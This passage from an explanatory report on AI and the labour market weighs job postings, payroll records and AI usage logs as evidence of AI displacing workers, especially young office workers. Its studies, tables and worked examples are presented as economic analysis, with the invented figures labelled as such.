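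The suppliers' figures also measure different things. Researchers who use Lightcast usually count new postings in a month, whereas LinkUp's charts show how many listings are active on a given day. A company that posts 100 jobs a month and leaves each one up for two months has 200 active listings. If it starts filling each job in one month instead of two, its active listings drop to 100, though it hires as many people as before.

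### When a posting is not a job

Employers sometimes advertise jobs they don't intend to fill. They may want a pool of applicants for later, or a rule may require them to advertise a post that a manager has already promised to a colleague. When they take these listings down, postings fall without any change in hiring. Postings also don't match openings one for one, since one advertisement may recruit 50 warehouse packers and a company may list one remote job in 20 cities.

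Many people get jobs without answering an advertisement. Suppose a company hires 100 people a year, 60 through advertisements and 40 through referrals and internal moves. If it shifts towards referrals and fills only 20 posts through advertisements, its postings fall by two-thirds while its hiring stays the same. AI could cause such a shift, because employers who receive thousands of machine-written applications have a reason to ask their staff for names instead. The drop in postings would then reflect a change in recruiting rather than in who does the work.

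Job postings are becoming a less accurate proxy for hiring, Zack Mabel, research director at Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, says in The Banner's *Hiring is slowing and unemployment rates are rising*. The government's survey of openings shows a similar mismatch. Openings rose by 214,000 in October 2026, but the hiring rate did not change, Irwin reported. Employers may still fill those openings, or they may have become slower to choose candidates.

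Entry-level postings can also fall because employers ask for more experience. *How AI and 'experience creep' are making it harder for new graduates* (Zillman, 2026) describes companies that want a fuller résumé for entry-level jobs. When an employer raises a job's requirement from one year of experience to three, the count of entry-level postings falls by one, though the job still exists. For a new graduate, the effect is much the same as if the job had disappeared, but this kind of drop is weaker evidence that AI has taken over any work.

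### The New York Fed's event study

The most direct test of whether AI has reduced job postings compares occupations in which people use it heavily with those in which they don't. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) makes this comparison using Lightcast data from 2018 to 2025.

The researchers began with an exposure score that Anthropic calculated from lists of the tasks in each occupation and records of AI use. A task scores higher if AI could in theory do most of it, if it appears in the records, and if people mostly hand it over to AI rather than work on it with AI. Each occupation gets a score from 0 to 1, with its tasks weighted by the time workers spend on them. About 40% of US workers are in occupations that score zero, and fewer than 10% are in occupations that score 0.4 or more.

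The researchers called an occupation highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2, and they got similar results with other cutoffs. They tracked the gap in postings between these occupations and the rest each quarter, relative to the third quarter of 2022, the last one before ChatGPT's release. This method accounts for some occupations always advertising more than others, and for ups and downs across the whole economy. For instance, if postings fell by 30% in highly exposed occupations and by 10% in the rest, the gap would be about 22%, because exposed postings would be at 70% of their starting level instead of 90%.

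Postings for exposed occupations fell relative to the rest, but the decline began before 2022, so something other than AI must have started it. If AI had caused a large part of the decline, the gap between the two groups should have stayed near zero until late 2022 and opened afterward, but the trend did not clearly change after ChatGPT appeared. The early gap also undermines the comparison, which assumes that the two groups would have moved together without AI. If they were already drifting apart, any later gap might be more of the same drift.

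Interest rates are the leading alternative explanation to AI. Wang and colleagues cite Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that exposed occupations are concentrated in information, finance and professional services, which are sensitive to borrowing costs. Postings for these occupations started to fall around the time the Federal Reserve began raising rates sharply in 2022.

The gap stopped growing after 2023, although AI systems improved enormously and many more people used them at work. That fits a one-time adjustment better than steady replacement. But it is weaker evidence than the early start, because exposed occupations should have recovered some ground as interest rates fell from late 2024, and the study can't rule out that AI held them back. The study also covers little of the period in which companies began to use agents on a large scale.

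A World Bank paper, *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by choosing a different comparison group. Liu, Wang and Yu compared occupations with similar overall exposure to AI but different chances of AI replacing the worker. They analyzed 285 million job postings from 2018 to mid-2025 and found that, after ChatGPT's release, postings for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 12% relative to the others. The gap grew from 6% in the first year to 18% in the third, a widening that the New York Fed looked for and did not find.

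One advantage of the World Bank design is that if high interest rates hurt all exposed occupations, they hurt both of its groups, so much of their effect drops out of the comparison. But replaceable jobs may differ in other ways, such as how easily a company can move them abroad or delay filling them in a slow year. Together, the two studies make it hard to blame AI for starting the slump in white-collar postings, but they leave open whether AI has deepened it for the most replaceable jobs.

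### Comparing industries and firms

Liu and Webber, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, asked whether employers that adopt more AI later post fewer jobs. Their first test covered 72 industries from September 2023 to November 2025. They used a Census Bureau survey of about 1.2 million businesses to find the share of firms in each industry that had used AI in the previous two weeks, or expected to within six months. They then compared that share with job postings one, three, six and twelve months later.

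Seven of the eight estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and seven of the eight were positive. At six months, an industry with 10 percentage points more AI use had about 0.3% fewer job postings. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 3%, which rules out a collapse but not a modest effect, since only about 10% of businesses used AI.

The second test followed more than a million firms and compared each firm's job postings with the share of its earlier postings that asked for AI or machine learning skills. The estimates are extremely precise. Even if AI had caused the whole relationship, which Liu and Webber do not believe, it would have raised postings in 2025 by 0.04% to 0.13%. The link was strongest after one month and gone after twelve, as one would expect if growing firms advertise for AI specialists and other workers at the same time.

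Liu and Webber's measure counts a firm as using AI only if it advertises AI-related jobs. It would miss the hypothetical manufacturer that bought its invoice-reading AI system from a supplier and would never need to advertise for a machine learning engineer. Only 5.5% of firms posted an AI-related job in 2025, about half the share that told the Census Bureau they used AI.

Both tests also use total postings, and Liu and Webber point out that increases in some occupations could hide a large drop in others. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, technical staff are about a tenth of employees. If technical jobs are also a tenth of hiring, the 7.6% fall they found in technical hiring would lower a firm's total hiring by less than 1%. The Federal Reserve result is good evidence that AI did not drive the national slowdown in postings up to late 2025, but weak evidence about any particular function.

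### Did listings give warning of the 2026 layoffs?

LinkUp's *AI Layoffs Show In Job Listings First* states that listings fell "weeks to months" before the layoff announcements at four companies that cut staff in 2026 and cited AI. A later LinkUp post, *Uber's Hiring Fell 54% Before It Announced a Single Job Cut*, adds a fifth company. The table uses LinkUp's own figures.

| Company | Fall in active listings | News of the layoffs | Lead time |
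|---|---|---|---|
| Block | About 330 to 65, late February 2026 | 26 February 2026 | Almost none |
| Oracle | About 4,500 to under 800, late February 2026 | Press reports on 5 March, dismissals on 31 March | About a week before the press, a month before the dismissals |
| Coinbase | About 580 to 110 (technical jobs only), from June 2025 | 5 May 2026 | Up to ten months |
| Sprout Social | About 60 to 5, from July 2025 | July 2026 | Up to a year |
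| Uber | About 1,730 to 790, from April 2026 | 2 September 2026 | Five months |

Block's job listings disappeared in the same week as the jobs. They had also fallen from about 330 to 125 in March 2025 but were back at their old level by January 2026, so an investor who checked a month before the layoffs would have seen no warning. At Oracle, managers who had already decided on layoffs probably took the listings down in preparation. Such a drop could be useful to a shareholder or an employee, but it gives no early notice that AI is taking over work.

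The longer lead times are less useful as warnings than they look because LinkUp measures them from the peak, which nobody can recognize at the time. Sprout Social's listings declined slowly for a year. A rule that flagged a company after a 50% fall would have caught this only well into that year, while one that reacted to the first small dip would have constantly flagged other companies.

The pattern does not depend on AI either. Uber did not give AI as a reason for its cuts, according to Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026). In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, Uber's openings also dropped, from 1,530 to about 1,260, in the weeks before it laid off 435 product and engineering staff, according to Business of Business, a news site. Coinbase was losing money in a cryptocurrency slump, which one analyst thought was the real cause of its layoffs.

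The more basic problem is that LinkUp, which sells the data, picked companies that had laid people off and then looked back at their listings. Its examples therefore can't show how often listings fall without layoffs following. The next table gives invented figures for 1,000 companies.

| | Layoffs within six months | No layoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listings fell by half or more | 30 | 144 | 174 |
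| Listings did not | 10 | 816 | 826 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Listings fell at three-quarters of the companies that later laid people off. However, of the 174 companies whose listings fell, only 30, or 17%, went on to have layoffs. A fall in listings is still informative, because the layoff rate among all the companies is 4%, but predicting layoffs from it would be wrong five times out of six. All of LinkUp's examples come from the 30 companies that had both falling listings and later layoffs.

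A fair test would include every company above a certain size and use only the listings visible at the time. It would set the rule in advance, for example by counting layoffs in the six months after a company's listings fall 50% below the previous year's average. It would compare each company with others in its industry, since a fall across all banks is weak evidence about any one of them. It would also report how many layoffs came without any fall in listings.

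Drops in job postings should be scored separately as a sign of absorption, because some of the 144 companies in the "no layoffs" column may have been shrinking through attrition as AI took over their work, as the accounts department did. Those companies count as false alarms if the aim is to predict layoffs, but as successes if it is to detect absorption. Identifying them requires data on staff as well as on postings. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses data of this kind, combining job postings with the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. We would learn far more from testing LinkUp's claim on that scale than from a sixth example.

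### Two opposite counts of entry-level jobs

LinkUp's data also support the most optimistic account of AI's effect on young workers. The University of Maryland's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) presents a study by the university's business school and LinkUp of 155 million US postings since the start of 2018. Entry-level jobs made up 12.6% of postings in 2025, a higher share than in any of the previous eight years except during the hiring surge after the pandemic. The study found no correlation across the economy between AI adoption and falling postings. Anil Gupta, who co-led it, suggests that AI may be shifting the advantage toward younger workers.

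LinkUp's *AI Jobs* (2026) reports that employers posted 532,475 entry-level jobs in the last quarter of 2025, 63% more than in the first quarter of 2018. The trend looks different when measured from the first quarter of 2022, when total postings peaked at just under 7 million. If an eighth of those were entry-level, as in 2025, there were about 880,000 entry-level postings at the peak, and the number has since fallen by about 40%.

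LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*, published in July 2026, seems incompatible with the Maryland study. It reports that active entry-level listings fell about 70%, from more than 60,000 in early 2022 to under 20,000 in early 2026. Total active listings were between 7 and 8 million, so entry-level jobs made up less than 0.3% of them by this count, compared with 12.6% of postings in the Maryland study.

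The two counts must define "entry-level" differently, because the gap is too large to be explained by the difference between active listings and new postings. At the Maryland rate of nearly 6,000 new entry-level postings a day, employers would have to take each one down within about four days to keep the active number under 20,000. The smaller count may include only advertisements that use the words "entry-level". Adecco Group (2026), a staffing company, warns that the term's meaning varies between countries and industries and that job titles alone can mislead. The 70% fall and the 12.6% share are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how each source defines the term.

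Even if the Maryland count is sound, it doesn't support Gupta's conclusion very well. The entry-level share can rise just because senior postings fall, with no improvement for graduates. The lack of a correlation between AI adoption and falling postings has the same weakness as in Liu and Webber's study, because a growing industry advertises for both AI staff and other staff. The same project's researchers were more careful a year earlier, when they wrote that a 17% fall in all postings suggested slower hiring rather than a drop in employment (University of Maryland, 2025). By the same reasoning, steady postings don't show that jobs are unaffected by AI.

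In New York City, by contrast, entry-level postings in computer and mathematical occupations have fallen by 49% since 2022, according to a Center for an Urban Future report described in Wilkins (2026), *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows*. This decline is again measured from the peak of the boom. Despite the headline, Wilkins adds that technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring and that these jobs would probably not come back even if every chatbot were switched off.

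### What a steady total can hide

A company's total job postings can hold steady while its junior postings fall. If it advertises for 40 junior analysts and 60 experienced staff one year, and for 15 and 85 the next, it has posted 100 jobs both times. Something like this may have happened in software. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that US listings for developers rose by 15% while employment among young developers fell by 20%, with senior and AI-related jobs leading the recovery.

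LinkUp interprets its own figures this way. Active listings for customer service representatives fell from about 150,000 in early 2022 to between 100,000 and 115,000, while listings for "forward-deployed engineers", who install AI systems at customers' offices, rose from about 300 to more than 5,000. The increase in engineering listings is large in percentage terms, but it amounts to fewer than 5,000 listings, compared with a loss of at least 35,000 in customer service. Most of the listings that kept the total steady must therefore have been for jobs unrelated to AI.

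The studies disagree about whether the mix of junior and senior jobs has changed. The New York Fed found that junior and senior postings within highly exposed occupations moved roughly in parallel. Borri and colleagues, whose data extend further into the period when AI agents were in use, found that companies more exposed to the growth of agents cut their postings for non-senior jobs, with no detectable change for senior ones. Raymond and Dillon found the drop in hiring almost entirely among juniors in code-heavy roles, so an average over all exposed occupations could easily miss such a change.

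Wang and colleagues looked at the content of the jobs as well as their number. They took 9.4 million Lightcast postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and used a language model to extract three to ten tasks from each. A second model classified each task by whether AI could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality. Each posting then had its own exposure score, so two postings for the same occupation could score differently.

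The average score can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from jobs they still advertise. Suppose half of all postings are for analysts, with a score of 0.6, and half are for repair technicians, with a score of 0.2. The average is 0.40. Later, analysts are only 40% of postings and their score has dropped to 0.5, which brings the average down to 0.32. The change in the mix alone would have lowered the average by 0.04, and the drop in the analyst score alone would have lowered it by 0.05. The combined fall is 0.08, which is 0.01 less than the sum, because the lower analyst score applies to a smaller share of postings.

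From the third quarter of 2023 onward, 52% of the decline in AI exposure came from changes in which jobs employers advertised, and 39.5% came from changes in the tasks listed for jobs in the same occupation, industry and level of seniority. The remaining 8.5% came from the combination of the two. Changes in which jobs were advertised accounted for 71% of the decline for senior jobs, while both changes contributed to the decline for junior jobs.

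Changes in the tasks that job postings list are the best sign that AI is taking over work. High interest rates can make a bank advertise for fewer analysts, but they give it little reason to drop report drafting from the job description. A fall in the junior share of postings within one occupation is a weaker sign, because a hiring slump can also cause it when experienced people are easy to find, and a fall in total postings is the weakest.

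Job postings are an imperfect record of what people do at work. Employers reuse old text for years, and some now use AI to write new postings, which could change the listed tasks even if the job stays the same. Average AI exposure partly recovered after its fall in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a steady transfer of work to AI.

In the accounts department, job postings could have worked well as an indicator at first. In the first year, a careful reader might have noticed that the company's advertisements for clerks no longer mentioned matching invoices with purchase orders. By the third year, there were no advertisements to read because the department had stopped hiring.

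## What do payroll records show about people who were never hired?

By the third year the accounts department was no longer advertising jobs, but the company still ran a payroll every month. Payroll records count the people an employer pays, so duplicate listings, recruiting through friends, and advertised jobs that nobody intends to fill don't distort them. If the records include ages and job titles, a researcher can also see whether a company has stopped hiring 23-year-old clerks while keeping its 50-year-old ones.

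In the United States, payroll records come from payroll companies and the government. ADP, the largest payroll company, processes pay for firms that employ more than 26 million people. Its records reach researchers within weeks, but few have access, and ADP hides the firms' names, so researchers can't check which ones use AI. For the government's records, employers file wage reports each quarter with state agencies, which pass them to the Census Bureau to link workers to employers (Equitable Growth, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, 2026). These records cover far more employers than ADP's but don't include occupations, and a study of them published in May 2026 uses data only up to mid-2025.

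### The gap among workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known study of ADP's records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), which treats young office workers as an early warning for everyone else. They published the first version in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026. Their main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that used ADP throughout the period from January 2021. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, based on ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to AI.

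Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end. They would have had 110 if they had kept pace with the others, so the shortfall is 19%. It was 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

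The shortfall came from reduced hiring. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and the drop in departures was no smaller in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. If layoffs had caused the shortfall, departures would have risen, especially in the most exposed occupations. The losses were also largest in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. Employment of the youngest workers grew by about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation that an occupation's AI use leaned towards automation. There was no such link between employment growth and use in which people work with the AI. Base pay has changed in much the same way in exposed occupations as in others.

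A cut in hiring shows up quickly in an age group this narrow. About a quarter of 22- to 25-year-olds turn 26 within a year, so the group shrinks unless employers keep adding to it. Suppose a company hires 100 people aged 22 every year and nobody leaves. It always has 400 employees in the age group. If it cuts this hiring by a fifth, the group falls to 320 after four years, a loss that would be hard to notice in a total staff of 8,000. Raymond and Dillon could not detect the effect of Copilot on the number of technical staff after a year, partly because they counted staff of every age.

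The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the main results monthly on a public dashboard. According to the 21 October 2026 update, employment of women aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations has shrunk by 4.5% a year since ChatGPT's release and by 5.4% in the past year. For men, the rates are 2.5% and 3.1%. The decline in exposed jobs has sped up, but the gap between the most and least exposed fifths has grown more slowly because the least exposed jobs have weakened too. Young women's employment in the least exposed fifth has grown by 1.3% a year since ChatGPT's release but fell by 3.6% in the past year. Only 6.4% of the sample works in that fifth, so the fall may be noise. If it isn't, young people are now also struggling to find work in the jobs least exposed to AI.

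### Interest rates, the technology slump and taxes

*Looking for the Ladder*, by Iscenko and Curto Millet for the Economic Innovation Group, calls the Stanford diagnosis flawed. Its main alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past changes in interest rates. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 17.8 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 17.9 without the adjustment.

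That test is weaker than it looks because its measure uses interest rate changes from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries such as construction. It may miss how higher borrowing costs affected software companies and consultancies in 2022. Stronger evidence against the interest rate explanation is that the gap kept growing after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

The end of the pandemic technology boom explains less than one might expect. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, the estimate for young workers barely changed, and when they left out technology firms, it was only slightly smaller. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026), only about one in ten college-educated workers are in high-tech industries, so a slump confined to those industries could not hurt graduates as a whole very much.

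A change in US tax law could explain some of the fall in employment among young software developers. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive to employ. But the change gave companies no reason to hire fewer customer service representatives, and employment among the youngest of them has fallen in much the same way.

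A general hiring slump is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* describes an economy in which firms keep their staff but hire less. This hurts new entrants most, because they all need someone to hire them. It could hurt them more in exposed occupations because many of these require a degree, so people start at 22 instead of 18. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree.

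### A decline that began in 2020

The most serious objection is that the timing of the decline suggests a return to normal after a pandemic boom. Among firms with records back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020, relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the boom and were complete by November 2022. A return to normal should have stopped there, but the decline continued for another 17 points.

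Their figures also allow a less favorable reading. The gap fell by 13 points in the nearly two and a half years before ChatGPT and by 17 points in the three and a half years after it. That is about 5 points a year in both periods, so the decline did not speed up when AI arrived. Their reply deals well with the idea that a temporary boom was wearing off, but not with the possibility that a slower change had been hurting young office workers since 2020.

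Remote work is one possible explanation for the drop in junior hiring, because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring mostly disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same calculation on ADP's records, the link with AI became stronger and the link with remote work faded. Because the same method gave opposite results on the two sets of records, neither result deserves much confidence.

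Education is the other candidate explanation, and the only one that greatly changes the main estimate. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks the relative fall from 18 points to 9. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. It is unclear whether adjusting for education is right. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, employers may have avoided them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller estimate is better. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach from textbooks. If employers are avoiding graduates for that reason, the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

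### How firm are the ADP numbers?

The first version of the study emphasized comparisons within firms. If a bank freezes all hiring, it hires fewer young analysts and fewer young security guards, so comparing the two groups within the same bank and month removes the effect of the freeze. That method gave the 13% decline that newspapers reported in 2025. The 19% in the new version comes from the simpler calculation above, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence that the gap grew by six points.

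The comparison within firms has become less convincing since then. The researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing occupation codes for many workers. With the original rules for choosing firms, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth of occupations is now about 5% rather than 11%, and could easily be due to chance. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth has held up, at about 12%. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

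ADP's clients are also unrepresentative of the country, because they are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers widened by 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but by only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, but differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than the rest.

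Revisions to the survey's population weights account for some of the mismatch. Young people who would once have joined an insurance company may also now be doing office work at a hospital or for a city government. If so, the ADP figures are correct for corporate offices but overstate the loss to young people.

### Census records and the missing backfill

Government records support the broad pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which tabulate jobs, hires and departures by age, industry and state. The data don't include occupations, so the paper measures AI exposure for a whole industry in one state, such as insurance in Ohio. In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.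 It stayed stable in less exposed industries. Hiring of young workers to replace people who had left dropped abruptly compared with such hiring of older workers in the same industries.

The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but a forecaster who watched only that rate would have wrongly concluded that the episode was over. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 40 a year, its rate is 40%. If it then shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 35, its rate is still about 40%, even though it hires five fewer people a year and has not replaced the 12 it lost.

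Tucker estimates that interest rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, or about 3 of the 12 points. Some of the trends shifted around the start of the pandemic, as they did in ADP's records. Hiring also fell puzzlingly fast, because few companies could have handed much work to a chatbot within weeks of its release. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024 with the fullest set of controls, and that other factors probably drove the earlier losses.

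### Firms that recruit people to install AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose data on résumés and postings came up earlier, studied individual firms instead of occupations. In the latest version of their paper, from May 2026, they count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of their 281,111 firms (under 4%) had done so, and these firms accounted for 16% of the jobs.

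Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began falling at the adopters at the start of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms, while senior employment did not change course. A stricter comparison, between juniors and seniors at the same firm, removes the effect of anything that hit the whole firm, and it also gave about 9%. Fewer junior staff left, but hiring fell much more.

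The timing is a problem here, as it was in the Census data. Only a few hundred of these firms had advertised for such a person before 2023, so the decline began before most of them had visibly adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that managers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. When they instead measured time from each firm's first such advertisement, they found no fall beforehand and an 8% fall two years later. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the earliest adopters account for much of the decline. If expectations did cause the decline, and managers expected too much of AI, some of the junior jobs could come back.

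### No effect at Danish workplaces

Denmark has the most complete records. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the late 2024 round, which asked whether they used chatbots and whether their employer encouraged it. The national statistics office linked the answers to monthly tax records of everyone's hours and earnings up to December 2024.

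Employers had adopted chatbots quickly, and 43% encouraged their use. People who used chatbots earned more than similar people who didn't, but they already did before ChatGPT existed. Since its release, earnings and hours have changed similarly in both groups, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not differ from the rest in employment, hiring or departures, including those of young workers. The March 2026 version of the paper, earlier titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, has more on how work changed inside these workplaces. About 17% of users at workplaces with active chatbot policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output.

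Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark, as in the United States. Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no more at workplaces that had adopted chatbots than at those that hadn't. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, because anyone comparing only occupations would have attributed the fall to AI.

| Records | Data end | Comparison | Result | Latest version |
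|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, US | June 2026 | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% shortfall | August 2026 |
| Linked wage records, US | Mid-2025 | Workers aged 22–24 in more and less exposed industries | 12% fall | May 2026 |
| Online résumés, US | March 2025 | Junior staff at firms that advertised for AI installers and at other firms | 9% fall after six quarters | May 2026 |
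| Surveys and tax registers, Denmark | December 2024 | Workplaces that encourage chatbots and those that don't | No detectable difference | March 2026 |

### Why the studies disagree

Adoption meant different things in the Danish and American firms. A Danish employer counts as an adopter if its staff say that it encourages chatbots. Even where employers did nothing, about 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the shares were 76% and 18% where employers encouraged chatbots but did nothing more, so most workers there still did not use one every day. The American adopters had made a much larger commitment by recruiting specialists to redesign their work. Raymond and Dillon's results for Copilot, which whole firms bought, also suggest that a company's own purchase matters.

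A comparison between firms also misses anything that affects them all. Suppose every employer, whether or not it uses chatbots, expects AI to do junior work soon and hires 10% fewer juniors. The study would then find no difference between adopters and non-adopters, even though a tenth of junior hires are missing. Economists call this the "missing intercept". Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge the problem and give reasons to think it is small. One is that the 11 occupations they studied kept a steady 20% of the country's working hours and earnings. That is reassuring about workers in general but is weak evidence about beginners, who are too few to move such a total.

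Total employment in the United States can also hide what is happening to young people's jobs. *The Bottom Rung*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a study that compared each local industry with the same industry in other states, such as oil and gas in Texas and in Oklahoma. The study found essentially the opposite of job losses in places more exposed to AI. Tucker also compared industries within states, but looked separately at people in their early twenties.

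All the American sources show that hiring of young people has fallen in work exposed to AI and that layoffs are not the reason. Their evidence that AI contributed is much weaker, particularly for 2023. The Danish null result is strong evidence against an effect from the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it cannot rule out an effect from agents, which few employers were using before the Danish data end. A later section covers how small an effect such studies could have detected.

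### The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest number in this debate comes from extending a past trend, not from comparing groups of workers. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* put white-collar employment 1.5 million below its earlier trend (Burning Glass Institute). Irwin and Brown report that if the growth of 2005–19 had continued, there would be about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million.

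The gap is less than 5% of the total, so small changes to the trend line alter it a lot. Over the roughly seven years from the end of 2019 to autumn 2026, a trend in white-collar employment growth that was lower by a quarter of a percentage point a year would shrink the gap to about 0.9 million, and one lower by two-thirds of a point would eliminate it. Slower growth is plausible even without AI, because baby boomers have been retiring. A line that starts in 2010, at the bottom of a recession, would probably be steeper and make the gap larger.

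A more recent starting point avoids the long line. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The last row of the table is based on an assumed total of about 120 million jobs in the rest of the economy in April 2023, which puts its growth at 3.7%.

| What would have happened otherwise | White-collar jobs expected (millions) | Missing jobs (millions) |
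|---|---|---|
| Employment stays at its April 2023 level | 32.6 | 0.7 |
| Growth a quarter of a point a year below the 2005–19 line | 32.8 | 0.9 |
| Growth along the 2005–19 line | 33.4 | 1.5 |
| Growth at the pace of the rest of the economy since April 2023 | 33.8 | 1.9 |

None of these assumptions is absurd, yet the highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest. All four estimates also include losses from other causes, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The report's figures on the mix of jobs are more telling. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021 in industries that use AI widely, but almost unchanged in the economy as a whole.

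### Counting jobs that never existed

Unlike a layoff, a job that an employer never created leaves no record, so researchers have to estimate what employment would have been without AI and subtract actual employment. They call the scenario without AI a *counterfactual*. It is based on the growth of less exposed occupations in the Stanford study, on firms without AI specialists in the résumé study, and on the years before the pandemic in the white-collar estimate.

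Comparisons between groups can also mislead because people move from one group to the other. Suppose there are 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If five who would have become analysts become nurses instead, the groups have 95 and 105 members. The method that gives 19% would then show exposed jobs almost 10% short, although everyone is working. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by only about 2% since November 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that growth in less exposed jobs has offset most of the decline, but not all of it. The 19% describes how far young people's work has shifted between occupations, not the share of them whom AI has put out of work.

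Unemployment figures also miss some people who were never hired. Atkinson and Yamco, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell mainly because fewer people moved straight into a job from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate. Layoffs and a low rate of job-finding among the unemployed were not the main reasons. If a graduate can't find a job and stays on for another degree, neither payroll records nor benefit claims show the lost opportunity.

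The accounts department's payroll, for example, shows that the staff fell from 40 to 30, but it doesn't show the two posts that the company budgeted for and then dropped. If a similar manufacturer without AI grew to 42 clerks over the same three years, AI would seem to have reduced employment by 12 jobs. If that manufacturer instead shrank to 36 clerks by moving some of the work abroad, the estimate would be six.

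## What do logs of AI use show about who does the work?

The accounts department's payroll shows that the number of its own employees fell from 40 to 30. It doesn't show that 10 agency workers also left, or who or what now checks the invoices. The AI system's supplier could find that out from its *usage log*, a record of what people or programs asked the system to do. The log would have shown invoices arriving in the first year, before anyone left.

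Logs also don't depend on how people answer questions about AI. When the Census Bureau changed the way it asks businesses about AI, the share that reported using it jumped, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026). But AI companies own the logs, and outsiders see only the summaries those companies choose to publish. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which chooses the sample, the categories and the timing.

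### From a broken lamp to a statistic

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI model to answer customers, and the company that sells the model wants to know how much customer support the model does. The company randomly samples 10,000 of the past week's million conversations. In one, a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, and the model looks up the order and sends a refund.

A second model reads the conversation and finds the closest task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of nearly 19,000 tasks for about 800 occupations. Here it picks a task of customer service representatives, resolving complaints by exchanging goods, refunding money or adjusting bills. It then labels the conversation as *automation*, in which AI completes the task, or *augmentation*, in which a person works through the task with AI. The refund was automation, but it would have been augmentation if a support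 worker had pasted the complaint into a chat window, asked for a draft reply and corrected it twice.

Finally, the company adds up the labels. If 500 of the 10,000 conversations match customer service representatives' tasks, and 350 of those are labeled automation, then customer service makes up 5% of the model's use, and 70% of that is automation.

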